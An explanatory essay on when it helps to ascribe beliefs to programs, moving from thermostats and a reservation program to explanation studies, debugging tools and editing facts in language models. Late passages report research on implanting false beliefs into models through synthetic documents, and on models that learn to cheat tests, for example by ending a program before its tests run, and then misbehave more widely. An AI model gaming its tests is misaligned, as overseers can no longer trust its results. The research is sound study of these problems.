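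Thermostats are like pain in this respect, because somebody may always invent another mechanism. But this doesn't answer Kim's question. We could test every mechanism on a closed list of three, but an open list requires us to make predictions about mechanisms we haven't tested, which is the step Kim doubted. Block, who had earlier imagined the machine with the stored conversations, likewise thought the distinction strengthened Kim's argument.

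Fodor also appealed to the success of the other sciences. In passages that Loewer quotes, he wrote that their very existence "testifies to reliable macro-level regularities" produced by physically different mechanisms, though he admitted that he did not know why there are any such regularities. His appeal shows at most that Kim's argument must go wrong somewhere. It doesn't help someone with a new thermostat decide which of her old generalisations to trust.

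Temperature is a better counterexample to a sweeping version of Kim's argument. According to the Stanford encyclopedia, the temperature of a gas is the average energy of its molecules' motion, but temperature is something else in a solid, where the molecules can only vibrate, and something else again in a plasma. Even a vacuum can have a temperature. Yet heat flows from the hotter thing to the colder one in all these cases, and a physicist would expect the same of a new material. So a law can carry over despite differences between its realisers. Kim could answer that physicists know why this law carries over, and that nobody has given a similar explanation for pain.

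### Why some generalisations carry over

Kim's opponents face another difficulty, which the philosopher Lawrence Shapiro put as a dilemma. Two corkscrews that differ only in colour, or only in whether they are steel or aluminium, do not pull a cork in really different ways. If two devices do work in really different ways, Shapiro expected the laws they share to be few and "numbingly dull", such as that all mousetraps can be used to catch mice.

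The statement "A thermostat turns the heat off when it believes the room is too hot" looks dull in this sense. If a new device didn't do this, we would say it was broken or not a thermostat. The statement carries over to every new mechanism because we use it to decide what counts as a thermostat.

But all three thermostats also have a gap between the temperature at which they turn the heat on and the one at which they turn it off, which the job description "keep the room at 20 degrees" doesn't mention. Without a gap, the furnace would keep switching on and off around 20 degrees and would soon wear out, so every designer has to prevent this. A small magnet can create the gap in the metal-strip thermostat, the weight of the rolling mercury creates it in the second, and a line of code creates it in the third. Anyone who understands the problem can predict that a thermostat with an unknown mechanism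 will have a gap too, and the prediction could turn out to be false.

Block's answer to Kim is that designers, natural selection and learning tend to produce the same features in response to the same problem, and that the laws of nature limit the possible solutions. Block called this limit the Disney Principle, because a teacup can think in a cartoon, but in the real world a thinking thing needs more structure than a teacup has. Features that arise this way should carry over to a new implementation, while accidents of one mechanism generally should not.

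He gave examples of both from psychology. Air force dentists found that pilots in unpressurised planes sometimes felt pain again from old dental work done without a local anaesthetic. Natural selection can hardly have favoured this, so we shouldn't expect it in a creature whose pains have a different physical basis. By contrast, Roger Shepard studied how readily people and animals treat a new thing like a familiar one, as when someone who enjoyed a new fruit looks for another like it. This readiness fell along the same kind of curve as the things became less alike, in cases as different as pigeons seeing colours and people hearing Morse code. Shepard also showed that, given some simple assumptions about a creature's needs, a good engineer would build this curve into it. Block would therefore expect to find the curve in any other evolved perceiver, and even in an all-purpose artificial intelligence.

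Block concluded that a category can be projectible for some properties and not for others, and to different degrees. The thermostats fit this: we can infer from a thousand metal-strip thermostats that the next thermostat will have a gap, whatever its mechanism, but not that it will work when crooked.

McCarthy had made a similar guess about minds. He concluded from his imagined robots in the Game of Life that any successful problem solver must have much of the mental structure that humans have, and that this structure is not an accident of evolution or physics. If he was right, generalisations about belief should carry over to new kinds of intelligent machine because those machines face the same problems. But he offered no proof, and Block warned that it is easy to invent a story about why a feature had to evolve. For instance, one could argue that every creature must find pain distracting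 so that it deals with the injury, but someone running from a bear on a sprained ankle would do better to ignore the pain.

Sometimes a law carries over simply because the mechanisms are less different than they look. The mercury switch and the metal strip both measure temperature by the bending of two metals, so a fact about how these metals age may apply to both but not to the digital sensor. Similarly, biologists have found that the same chain of chemical signals helps turn short-term memories into lasting ones in fruit flies, sea slugs and mice. *The Autonomy of Psychology and Beyond* argues that the evidence for multiple realisation is much weaker than Fodor assumed. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science leaves the matter for scientists to settle case by case, and judges that memory, unlike water, is probably realised in several ways.

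### Similar representations and similar beliefs

Researchers can test whether different systems converge by training many neural networks and comparing them. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks trained on different data and for different purposes represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they become more capable, which they called the Platonic representation hypothesis. They compared networks by checking whether items that were close together in one network's activations were also close together in another's. Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with image models about which items were alike. But agreement was low, at about 0.16 on a scale that goes up to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this counted as strong.

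A perfect score on such a measure would not show that two networks had the same beliefs, because networks with opposite beliefs can also get one. Suppose that each network places every statement at one of two points on a line, +1 if it treats the statement as true and −1 if it treats it as false. If the networks disagree about every statement, their arrangements are mirror images. The distances between statements are the same in both, so the measure gives a perfect score.

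Two systems can also represent the same belief differently, as the two versions of the delivery cart did with the belief that the door was locked. To find out whether two systems share a belief, we have to look at how each one uses its representation as well as how the representation is arranged.

Similar networks may also be less independent than they seem. Many language models learn to predict the next word from much the same text. If a hundred of them share a belief, their agreement may be like that of a hundred pieces of jadeite that are all green. It gives us good reason to expect the belief in the next model trained on that text, but much less reason to expect it in a robot that learned by moving around a house.

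### Predicting a new implementation

Before we rely on a generalisation about a new system, we can ask whether the system could do its job and still be an exception. A thermostat can't do its job without turning the heat off in a hot room, so that generalisation only restates the job. It could do its job without a gap between the temperatures at which it turns the heat on and off, but designers avoid this because it would wear out the furnace. We have no similar reason to expect a thermostat to work when it hangs crooked, since nothing about the job makes it unlikely that the thermostat has to hang straight. Of these three generalisations, only the one about the gap tells us something new about an unfamiliar thermostat that we have good reason to believe.

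Smolin and Wilder's study of language models passes the first part of this test. The weaker models often answered medical questions without acting consistently on one degree of belief. The strongest models, from several companies, fitted the formula well, which is some reason to expect that the next capable model will too. This may be because a model that acts inconsistently on its beliefs makes more mistakes, so training that reduces mistakes also makes the model more consistent. Smolin and Wilder did not test this explanation.

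In that study, the form of the relation between belief and action carried over between models. Someone with a new model still has to find out how sharply it acts on its beliefs and ask it how confident it is about a particular patient.

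## Understanding a program more easily than from its code

A statement about what thermostats believe can apply to many mechanisms because it leaves out how they work. McCarthy's fourth reason is that leaving out such detail can also make a single program easier to understand. In *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, he imagined a heating controller that knows what temperature each member of a family likes, detects who is in the room, and works out a compromise. The real details are in a technical appendix to its long brochure. Someone who finds the room too hot can still think of sensible explanations. Perhaps the controller is trying to cool the room but a valve has stuck, or it has mistaken her for Grandpa, expects Grandpa to come in and considers him more important, or has forgotten what she likes. A child who couldn't read the appendix could still ask someone to tell the controller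 that Grandpa isn't there.

The fourth reason claims that a description in terms of beliefs is quick to grasp, leads people to expect the right behaviour, and helps them understand how the program works. One of these claims can be true when another is false. People may quickly grasp a description that is wrong, and a description that gives a customer all the information she needs may be useless to a programmer who has to change the code.

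### A program that reserves tables

The following program takes reservations at a restaurant for one evening. For each table, `holder` contains a customer's name, or nothing if the table is free.

```
 1  when someone asks for a table:
 2      if holder[table] is empty:
 3          holder[table] = name
 4          confirmed[table] = no
 5          asked_at[table] = now
 6          reply "Reserved. Please confirm."
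 7      otherwise:
 8          reply "Sorry, that table is taken."
 9  when someone confirms a table:
10      if holder[table] = name:
11          confirmed[table] = yes
12  every hour, for each table:
13      if confirmed[table] = no and asked_at[table] is over 24 hours ago:
14          holder[table] = empty
```

In terms of beliefs, the program thinks a table is taken as soon as somebody asks for it. If that person doesn't confirm within about a day, it concludes that she isn't coming and thinks the table is free again. This description takes a few seconds to understand and is enough to answer most of a customer's questions. If Amina Khan asks for the table by the window, the program will refuse the next person who asks for it, but that person could get the table two days later if Amina forgets to confirm. The description would still be right if a programmer replaced the hourly check with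 a separate timer for each table.

A customer might also draw false conclusions from it. Suppose Amina can't remember whether she reserved a table, so she asks for it again. A waiter who believed the table was hers would tell her so, but the program replies that it is taken. If she then confirms as "A. Khan", a waiter would probably understand, but line 10 requires exactly the same name, so nothing happens and she loses the table a day later without warning.

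A programmer also couldn't tell from the description whether the computer handles requests one at a time. If it doesn't, it could start on a second request between lines 2 and 3 and give two customers the same table, just as two cash machines could pay out the same 40 dollars.

But we could also summarize the program without mentioning beliefs, by saying that it holds a table for about a day and then releases it unless the customer confirms. This is shorter and just as easy to follow. McCarthy's fourth reason compares beliefs only with the details in the listing, but any good summary leaves out most of those details.

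In the 1983 essay, he set a stricter standard, that we should describe a machine in human terms when doing so lets us say something we can't say as conveniently in another way. The reservation program meets this standard when its records are wrong. Suppose Amina confirms with a waiter who forgets to enter it, and she arrives to find someone else at her table. It is hard to explain the mistake more conveniently than by saying "It didn't know she had confirmed." Likewise, saying "it thinks I'm Grandpa" is much easier than explaining how the heating controller matches sensor readings to stored preferences.

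### What people like to hear

Researchers have tested belief-based explanations on belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, programs that store explicit beliefs and goals and use them to choose plans. These agents are a favourable case for McCarthy because the explanations can be taken directly from their code.

Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, asked 33 people about a kitchen robot that did surprising things. In one example, a user asks the robot to put the cups from the table into the dishwasher, but it first goes to open the dishwasher because it can't open the door with its hands full. Participants rated how useful they found six kinds of explanation, on a scale from 1 to 5.

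| Content of the explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| The facts that mattered to this decision | 4.38 |
| The same facts and an unnecessary further action | 4.06 |
| Many of the robot's current beliefs | 3.88 |
| Many of its current intentions | 3.34 |
| Its overall goal | 1.59 |
| The action alone | 1.53 |

People preferred the few facts that mattered to a long list of beliefs. An engineer could state those facts without any mental terms, so the ratings are better evidence for giving relevant facts than for attributing beliefs. The overall goal probably scored badly because the user had given the robot its task and already knew the goal. This fits *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a review of research on how people explain behaviour. It reports that people generally prefer explanations that mention desires to ones that mention beliefs, and that they leave out beliefs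 already clear to the listener.

The best kind of explanation may also depend on the audience. According to TU Delft's course page *Types of explanations*, both adults and children preferred explanations by goals, whereas earlier work by Harbers favoured beliefs for people new to a task. Kaptein's *Explaining Robot Behaviour* found that individuals differed in the kind of explanation they liked.

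People are also selective when they ascribe beliefs. In an experiment in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation* (2025), participants ranked statements about what the player of a game believed was in some boxes. The single factor that best explained these rankings was whether a belief helped cause the player's behaviour. Whether the belief was accurate explained them less well. Selecting beliefs this way keeps a description short, but a detail that didn't matter to the last action may matter to the next one.

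*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compared explanations that cite a purpose with mechanical ones. Fifty-four people watched short animations of traffic and explained what one car did. Separate questions covered why the car acted as it did to reach its goal, what had influenced it, and what changes would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated the answers.

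Answers about the car's goal and answers about what had influenced it got almost the same ratings, and both did better than answers about what would have changed its behaviour. Asking for a purpose therefore produced no better explanations than asking for a mechanism. For a car that turned a corner and stopped at a crossing, an answer about its goal mentioned obeying the law and keeping pedestrians safe, and scored 4.8 out of 5. An answer about what had influenced the car mentioned the waiting pedestrians and the sharp turn, and scored 4.78.

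But people often mixed the two kinds of explanation. Whatever the question, they tended to rate an answer higher if they thought it referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. This was the best predictor of rated quality that Gyevnar and colleagues found, but the same people made both judgements, and liking an answer may have made them more likely to think it referred to these things. Telling the people who explained the car's behaviour that it drove itself made no difference.

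*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) analysed answers from 104 people about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. One group read full explanations, which gave all the beliefs, goals and preferences behind an action. Another read short explanations, which covered only why the system did one thing instead of another. A third got no explanation. For example, a full explanation of why an agent fetched its own staff card before getting coffee gives six reasons. An explanation of why it didn't borrow a colleague's card needs only two, that it had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

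Neither short nor full explanations made people trust the systems significantly more than no explanation did. In two of the six scenarios, people who read full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who read none. The short explanations produced more trust than the full ones, with median scores of 3.5 against 3.0 out of 5 for the pancake robot, although people didn't consistently prefer them. The short explanations improved people's sense of understanding in only one scenario. Whether people like an explanation may therefore be a poor indicator even of whether it makes them feel that they understand.

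### Whether people expect the right behaviour

Wang, Gyevnar, Winikoff and their colleagues collected ratings, so their results don't show whether people could predict what the robot or car would do next. Gyevnar and colleagues report that in earlier studies of simple systems, people predicted better when told what would have changed a decision, such as that a driver would have been under the alcohol limit after three drinks, than when given mechanical explanations. In the driving study, people gave this kind of explanation the lowest ratings. Amina might still learn more from "you would have kept the table if you had confirmed under the same name" than from any account of what the program believed.

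To predict what a program will do from its beliefs, people also have to ascribe the right ones. Psychologists test this ability in children with a story in which Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Sally should look in the basket when she returns, because she still believes the marble is there. *Some Adults Fail the False-Belief Task When the Believer Is a Robot* (2020) put a robot in Sally's place, and some adults got the answer wrong. They may have assumed that the robot could track the marble some other way, which would be reasonable with a real robot. It is hard to tell what a machine believes without knowing how it gets its information.

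### Beginners who assume a hidden mind

The clearest evidence of harm comes from people learning to program. Pea (1986), in *Language-independent conceptual "bugs" in novice programming*, described errors that students made from primary school to college, whatever programming language they used. He divided the errors into three classes, which we can illustrate with the reservation program:

- *Parallelism.* A student assumes that several lines are active at once. She might expect line 2 to keep watching the table and reserve it when it becomes free, although the computer checks only once for each request.
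- *Intentionality.* A student credits the program with goals or foresight. She might expect it to avoid giving one table to two customers simply because that is what a reservation program is for.
- *Egocentrism.* A student assumes that the program contains more of her meaning than she has written. She might leave out line 14 because it is obvious to her that an unconfirmed table becomes free.

Pea traced all three to a "superbug", the default assumption that a hidden mind in the programming language can work out what the programmer means. Tenenberg and Ben-David Kolikant, in *Computer Programs, Dialogicality, and Intentionality*, quote him as saying that novices are likely to "vehemently deny" that a computer can think, yet behave as if it could interpret them. So teaching students that computers don't think would not be enough to prevent the error, since most already say so.

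The students' error also differs from the ascriptions McCarthy defended. They credit the program with understanding their wishes, although nothing it does depends on understanding them. McCarthy preferred to ascribe fewer beliefs, which would rule this one out. A student who asked what the program believed at line 2 could answer only that the table had no holder at that moment, and might then notice her mistake.

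In 2014, Tenenberg and Ben-David Kolikant knew of "virtually no systematic studies" of how common it was for students to treat the computer as having a mind. They also left open whether teaching could change this. Pea's work is good evidence that the error exists, but it doesn't show that teachers cause it by talking about what programs believe.

Saeed Dehnadi and Richard Bornat thought beginners had to accept that a computer follows meaningless rules. Wheeler (2013), in *Don't anthropomorphize computers, they hate that*, recounts their finding that people who consistently applied rules learned to program more easily than people who looked for meaning. A 2008 follow-up seemed to contradict this, but a 2009 analysis of six replications supported it. Bornat later retracted the most extravagant claims in their first paper, though he still thought the effect was real. But the test measured consistency,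 and a student could reason consistently about a program's beliefs.

### Experts who talk the same way

Many experienced programmers say that a program wants something or got confused, even though, according to the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang that Wheeler quotes, they are among the people who know best how computers work. One explanation it gives is that saying "it got confused" lets a programmer consider her own mistake with some detachment. Wheeler's own explanation is that human languages developed for talking about people, so "the program got confused" is much shorter than saying that it took a different path from the one its programmer expected. He sees no problem with this as long as both speaker and listener understand what the words mean.

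Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, similarly distinguishes between ascribing beliefs to a robot and thinking that those beliefs really exist. But he notes that few studies of human-robot interaction set out to examine whether people think such beliefs exist. Tenenberg and Ben-David Kolikant assume that experts think about a computer in terms of its design when they program it. The claim that mental terms don't mislead experts therefore rests mostly on experts' own accounts.

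It is still plausible for ordinary programming. A programmer who relied on a program having a hidden mind would write code that failed, and she would soon learn from the failures. Researchers who study language models are less protected from this mistake, because they can't read a model's numbers as they would read fourteen lines of code.

In *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, Ibrahim and Cheng (2025) measured how often computer scientists describe their systems in human terms. They used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit better than "it" in place of a word such as "system" or "model". In 158,847 abstracts, the share with at least one sentence where "he" or "she" fit better rose from 34% in January 2023 to 40% in December 2024. For papers about large language models, it rose from just over 40% to 48%.

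These figures measure how common the language is, not whether it misleads anyone. As evidence that it can mislead, Ibrahim and Cheng rely on examples of assumptions that may come with it. One is that exams written for people are a good measure of what models can do. Language models can fail in ways people don't, such as doing worse on a task that is rare in their training text. A researcher who concludes from an exam that a model knows how to do a task may not think to test an unusual version of it. Another example is calling a false statement a "hallucination", which obscures that a model produces true and false statements in the same way, by predicting words.

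Ibrahim and Cheng want researchers to consider other approaches alongside human comparisons, which they credit with useful advances such as having models reason step by step. Some of the assumptions they criticise, such as the idea that chat is the best way to use a model, have little to do with ascribing beliefs.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review by Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), collects 21 concerns about treating AI systems as human. It introduces the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind fluent text, much as people see faces in clouds. Freire and colleagues suggest that people who know a system is a computer may still respond to it as if it had a human mind. If so, experts may resemble Pea's students more than Wheeler allows, though the review doesn't measure how often this happens. Freire and colleagues recommend describing the particular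 capacities a system has demonstrated, which is close to McCarthy's practice of ascribing mental qualities one at a time.

### What ease of understanding justifies

When two descriptions of a program are both accurate enough for the purpose, it makes sense to choose the one that is easier to understand. But ease of understanding isn't evidence of accuracy. The easiest description to understand is that the program has a hidden mind that knows what we want, which is false. So the fourth reason supports talking about a program's beliefs only if we check that what we say is accurate. It favors beliefs over a plain summary only where the summary would be clumsier or would leave out something the listener needs.

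A customer can check a description by trying cases where the program might differ from a person, such as confirming under a shorter name. If the description fails, she can often correct it without reading the code, for example by saying that the program thinks A. Khan and Amina Khan are different people. The corrected description is still easier to remember than line 10, and she can see from it that she should use the same name next time. A programmer who wants to know whether two customers can get the same table has to look at lines 2 and 3 and find out how the computer runs them.

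## Finding faults by looking for a false belief

McCarthy's fifth reason for attributing beliefs to a program is that they can guide the search for a fault. Amina Khan may be content to learn that the restaurant's program didn't know she had confirmed her table, but whoever maintains the program also has to find out why it didn't know and fix the cause so that the next customer doesn't lose their table.

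This reason depends on McCarthy's premise that the ascribed beliefs are close to the designer's plan. A designer who wants a program to release unconfirmed tables has to give it somewhere to record confirmations, so "it doesn't know she confirmed" refers to something a technician can find. The technician starts from this false belief and reads only enough of the program to trace it.

For Amina's table, the technician looks at `confirmed[table]` and finds "no". Only lines 4 and 11 change this record. Line 4 sets it to "no" when somebody first asks for the table, and line 11 sets it to "yes" if the name passes the comparison in line 10. So either nobody entered her confirmation, or somebody entered it under a different name. The technician has read three of the fourteen lines, and might not have needed to read many more in a program of 100,000 lines.

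### A program that will not run

McCarthy applied the method to a time-sharing system, a program that divides one computer's time and equipment among many users. Such systems often stay in use for years while people who didn't write them make small changes. Suppose a user complains that the system won't run his program. McCarthy listed four beliefs that might explain this, and remarked that testing them often takes "surprisingly little understanding of the internal workings". He didn't describe the tests, but simple ones would do:

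| The system may believe that | A test | If the test confirms it, look at |
|---|---|---|
| the user doesn't want to run | List the programs that are waiting. His is missing. | the code that receives users' commands |
| he has just run | Try again when nobody else is using the computer. The program runs. | the record of his last turn, and the clock |
| he has used up his quota | Raise the quota. The program runs. | the code that adds up his usage |
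| his program needs something unavailable | Run a tiny program that needs no special equipment. It runs. | the list of equipment in use |

These tests show what the system believes, but not whether the belief is false. If the user has used up his quota, the system is working properly. But suppose his quota is 10 hours a month, he has used 2, and the system has recorded 120. Two hours is 120 minutes, so somebody has probably changed the code to count minutes as hours. The technician needs to read only the code that writes to this record.

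The premise holds here because no time-sharing system could work without keeping track of requests, turns, quotas and equipment. Someone who has never seen the program's listing can work out that these records must exist. This greatly helps people who maintain a program they didn't design.

### A valve that would not close

McCarthy's other case came from his own house. Thermostats upstairs and downstairs signaled a central system when to send hot water to each area, and another thermostat controlled when the furnace heated the water. When it became too hot upstairs, the suspicion was that either the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was too cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. The downstairs controller could not turn off the flow of water because a valve was stuck. The plumber came once to find the fault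 and again to replace the valve.

Suspecting a false belief was still useful because it suggested what to check. If the upstairs thermostat was signaling for heat in a hot room, its belief was false. If it wasn't, the fault was somewhere else. We expect a system to act on its beliefs and goals unless something prevents it, so once we know its beliefs are correct, we should check the parts that carry out its actions. For example, if we say that a system tried to turn off the water but couldn't, we know to check the valve.

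However, McCarthy didn't say how the plumber found the fault. A plumber with a checklist that went from the thermostats to the controls to the valves could have found it without mentioning beliefs. The case shows that the method can help even when every suspected belief turns out to be true, but not that it works better than a checklist.

McCarthy also wanted a system that would know whether its actions had succeeded, report failures and adapt to them. His own system couldn't turn off the water, and didn't know that it couldn't. His household adapted by turning everything off until the house had cooled, then letting both floors warm up together. The system could physically have done the same, but lacked the knowledge. A system that kept track of its valves would make this kind of fault easier to find, though it would also have more beliefs that could be false.

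### Tools that work back from the symptom

Programmers now have tools that follow much of McCarthy's method, mostly without using the word "belief". In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro developed algorithmic debugging, in which a tool shows the programmer the results of individual steps and she marks each one as correct or incorrect. Suppose a program charges a restaurant customer 62 dollars for dishes that cost 30 and 20, although the service charge should be 10%. The programmer confirms that the dishes come to 50 dollars but rejects the service charge of 12 dollars. If everything that went into the service charge was correct, the fault must be in the procedure that calculates it, and she has located it without reading any code.

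In effect, the tool prompts her to say which of the program's conclusions are false. Her answers supply what the designer intended, which the tool can't determine by itself. In the best case, each answer rules out half of the remaining steps, so about ten answers are enough for 1,000 steps.

In *Designing the Whyline* (2004), Ko and Myers presented the first version of the Whyline, a tool for Alice, a programming environment for making animations. Programmers could ask why something had or hadn't happened on the screen, and the tool showed them the events in the program that were responsible.

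*Finding Causes of Program Output with the Java Whyline* (Ko and Myers, 2009) described a version for Java, a language professionals use. One of its examples is a 500-line painting program that drew lines in the wrong colours. In an earlier study, people had taken a median of 10 minutes to find the cause, mostly by searching the code for the word "color". With the Whyline, a user clicks on a line, asks why it has its colour, and follows the answer back to the code that sets the amount of blue from the green slider.

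Ko and Myers tested the Whyline on 20 master's students in software engineering. Ten used it and ten used a conventional debugger, which lets a programmer pause a program at chosen lines and step through it. The two tools otherwise had the same interface. The students had up to 30 minutes for each of two real problems in ArgoUML, a 150,000-line program that none of them knew. They had to find the cause of each problem and recommend a change.

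| Problem | Solved with the Whyline | Solved with the conventional debugger |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a checkbox that does nothing | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| A list omits an item that has the same name as another | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The Whyline group also solved the first problem about twice as fast. The students with the conventional debugger relied heavily on text searches. They often read the faulty code, decided it was unimportant and never returned to it. The study was small, and neither group could edit the program, although programmers often make edits when looking for a fault. The results may not apply to people who already know the code.

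The experiment supports the part of McCarthy's method in which the programmer starts from the symptom and reads only the code that might have caused it. It didn't test whether thinking in terms of beliefs helps, because the Whyline's answers describe events in the program. Ko and Myers noted that the tool often helped people find the faulty code without helping them understand what was wrong with it, since it has no information about what the program is supposed to do.

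In the second problem, ArgoUML collected the items' short names in a set, which can't contain the same name twice, so the second item disappeared. If we say that the program believes two items with the same name are the same item, we explain the mistake as well as locate it.

Some programs, like the kitchen robot described earlier, store explicit beliefs and goals, so a tool can answer questions in those terms. Before studying explanations of a pancake-making robot, Michael Winikoff adapted the Whyline's questions to such programs. Suppose a programmer asks why an agent fetched its own staff card instead of borrowing a colleague's, and learns that the agent believed the colleague was out. If she knows the colleague was in, she has found a false belief and can ask which message or observation it came from. McCarthy's premise holds almost by definition here, because the designer wrote the program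 in terms of beliefs.

### Changing a fact in a language model

Engineers choose a language model's general structure and the text it learns from, but training sets its billions of weights, so nobody designs its beliefs. Training favours whatever works, much as natural selection does, so beliefs may still explain what a model does. But a technician can't use a designer's plan to work out where a false belief might be.

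In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues tried to find and change individual facts inside a model. Their method for finding them, causal tracing, works as follows:

1. Give the model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of". In one example, it gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3%.
2. Add random noise to the numbers that represent "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.1%.
3. Run the noisy prompt again, but restore the original activations in one part of the model. If the probability recovers, that part carries information about the answer.
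4. Repeat this for other parts of the model.

On average, the largest effects were in the earlier layers, in the components that process each token separately. Meng and colleagues then built ROME, an editing method that treats the weights of one such component as a memory. ROME changes the weights so that the model's representation of the Space Needle retrieves, say, "London" instead of "Seattle".

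This looks much like McCarthy's method, since it finds where the model stores a belief and changes it there. But Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that knowing where a fact was stored didn't help in deciding where to edit it. They took 652 facts that an open model called GPT-J knew, traced each one, and tried to replace it with a falsehood at several different layers. They scored each edit by the share of the greatest possible improvement it achieved. For example, an edit that raises the probability of the false answer "London" from 2% to 51% gains 49 of a possible 98 points and scores 0.5.

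The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success. Adding the tracing results for each fact raised this to only 94.8%. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing had located there. Hase and colleagues also tried four other versions of the task, such as erasing a fact instead of replacing it. In one version, the tracing results were related to success, but the choice of layer still predicted it much better.

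One possible explanation is that an edit can override the old answer without replacing it where the model stores it. ROME's average score was above 0.96 at every layer tested except the last. Similarly, McCarthy's household could stop the overheating by turning off the whole system, but that would not be evidence that the main switch was faulty.

Causal tracing may still correctly show where models generally recall facts. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds the same general location in a different type of language model, which fills in missing words instead of always predicting the next one. A general location is enough to choose a layer where editing usually works. Hase and colleagues found that tracing a particular fact doesn't improve on that choice.

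Repeated edits can also damage a model. *ALOE* (2026) compares editing methods over sequences of up to 1,301 edits. On two Llama models, ROME and two other established methods lost almost all their ability to change facts in one standard test. ROME kept working on a Qwen model but often changed answers that should have stayed the same. The paper's new method, also called ALOE, changed at least 95.5% of the facts it was supposed to change and left at least 98.1% of unrelated answers unchanged.

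### Changing an answer without changing a belief

Even a precise edit may not change what a model believes. Under McCarthy's condition about obvious consequences, a model that believes the Space Needle is in London should also believe it is in Britain. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (Hase, Hofweber and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve difficulties with treating edits as changes of belief.

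Some difficulties with editing a model's beliefs concern what it should believe afterwards. If we tell it that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau come from the same country, should it conclude that both are American, that both are Canadian, or that both come from somewhere else? Other difficulties concern whether the model has a belief to edit. A model that can write in the voices of many people may have no single set of beliefs, so an edit may change what one character says but not what another says.

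To compare edits with a clear standard, Hase and colleagues trained a small language model on an artificial world of 100,000 facts. Some facts made others more likely, so where people studied, for example, affected which jobs they probably had. A separate statistical model used Bayes' rule to calculate what a rational believer would conclude from the training text and each edit.

In one case, researchers edited a model to change its answer about where a woman called Grace Stone Coates had studied. The edit should also have changed its answer about her most likely job from Hollywood producer to politician, but it didn't. The model also didn't accept the new fact when the same sentence was followed by "is true". Across the experiment, the model gave the new answer to the edited question every time, but when an edit should also have changed the answer to a related question, it got that answer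 right only 1% of the time.

The model was very small and hadn't learned what words like "not" and "or" meant, so a larger one might do better. But the result resembles the wrong birthdays scattered through Block's list of conversations. If an edit changes one answer but not the answers that depend on it, the technician hasn't fixed the underlying fault.

### How firmly a model holds an implanted belief

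Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether training could implant beliefs more thoroughly than editing. They had a language model write 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, as if a false fact were true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with ordinary web pages. They compared this method, called synthetic document finetuning, with a recent editing method and with telling the model the false fact in a prompt.

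One of the 24 false facts was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests covered three aspects of belief:

- *Generality.* Does the model use the fact when it writes code for a smart oven, or estimates what a bakery spends on maintaining equipment?
- *Robustness.* Does it keep to the fact when another model argues against it, or when a prompt warns it that its training included something false?
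- *Internal representation.* Do probes classify the false fact as true?

The editing method did badly throughout. When prompted, the model often used the false fact but tended to abandon it under pressure. Training on documents produced beliefs that usually passed all three kinds of test, unless they contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, instead of the square, used the false law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

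Stricter probes could still distinguish most of the implanted falsehoods from real knowledge, though not the most plausible ones. Slocum and colleagues pointed out that this doesn't prove the model disbelieved the falsehoods, since the probes may have detected something else peculiar to the artificial documents.

This method normally requires a new round of training for every set of facts. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead trained one model to believe whatever fact appeared in a marked part of its prompt. They counted an answer as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions about facts absent from the training, the share of answers showing belief rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. When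 users pushed back, these beliefs were weaker than those produced by separate training. Sutradhar and Roger also trained a version of the model to stop mentioning the prompt, but warned that its high scores were harder to trust because the training targeted the behaviour the test measured.

Another experiment casts doubt on the tests themselves. Models that learn to cheat in training, such as by ending a program before its tests can run, sometimes go on to misbehave in unrelated ways. Telling a model during training that such cheating is acceptable can prevent the unrelated misbehavior. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, asked whether they could get the same protection by implanting that belief beforehand, using about 56,000 documents that presented cheating as a useful way to expose flaws in tests.

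The model scored well on tests of the implanted belief, which included direct questions, related tasks and adversarial debate. But when it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the other models. When documents instead linked cheating with certain ethical views, models that learned to cheat adopted those views, as intended. Jose and Stastny concluded that such training can create new associations but does not easily override existing ones.

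This matters for repairs because correcting a false belief usually means overriding something the model has already learned. Most of these experiments also replace truths with falsehoods. Hase and colleagues cited earlier evidence that this is easier than correcting a model's own mistakes, so the methods may be worse at correcting false beliefs than these experiments suggest.

### From a false belief to the training data

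McCarthy's method worked better in a case at the AI company Anthropic. Early versions of its model Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to people who had written only in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues investigated this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), using a tool that describes a model's activations in words. One language model turns the activations into a description, and another tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. The two are trained together to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible.

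The descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was really Russian. One user's message mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions referred to that language well before the model started using it.

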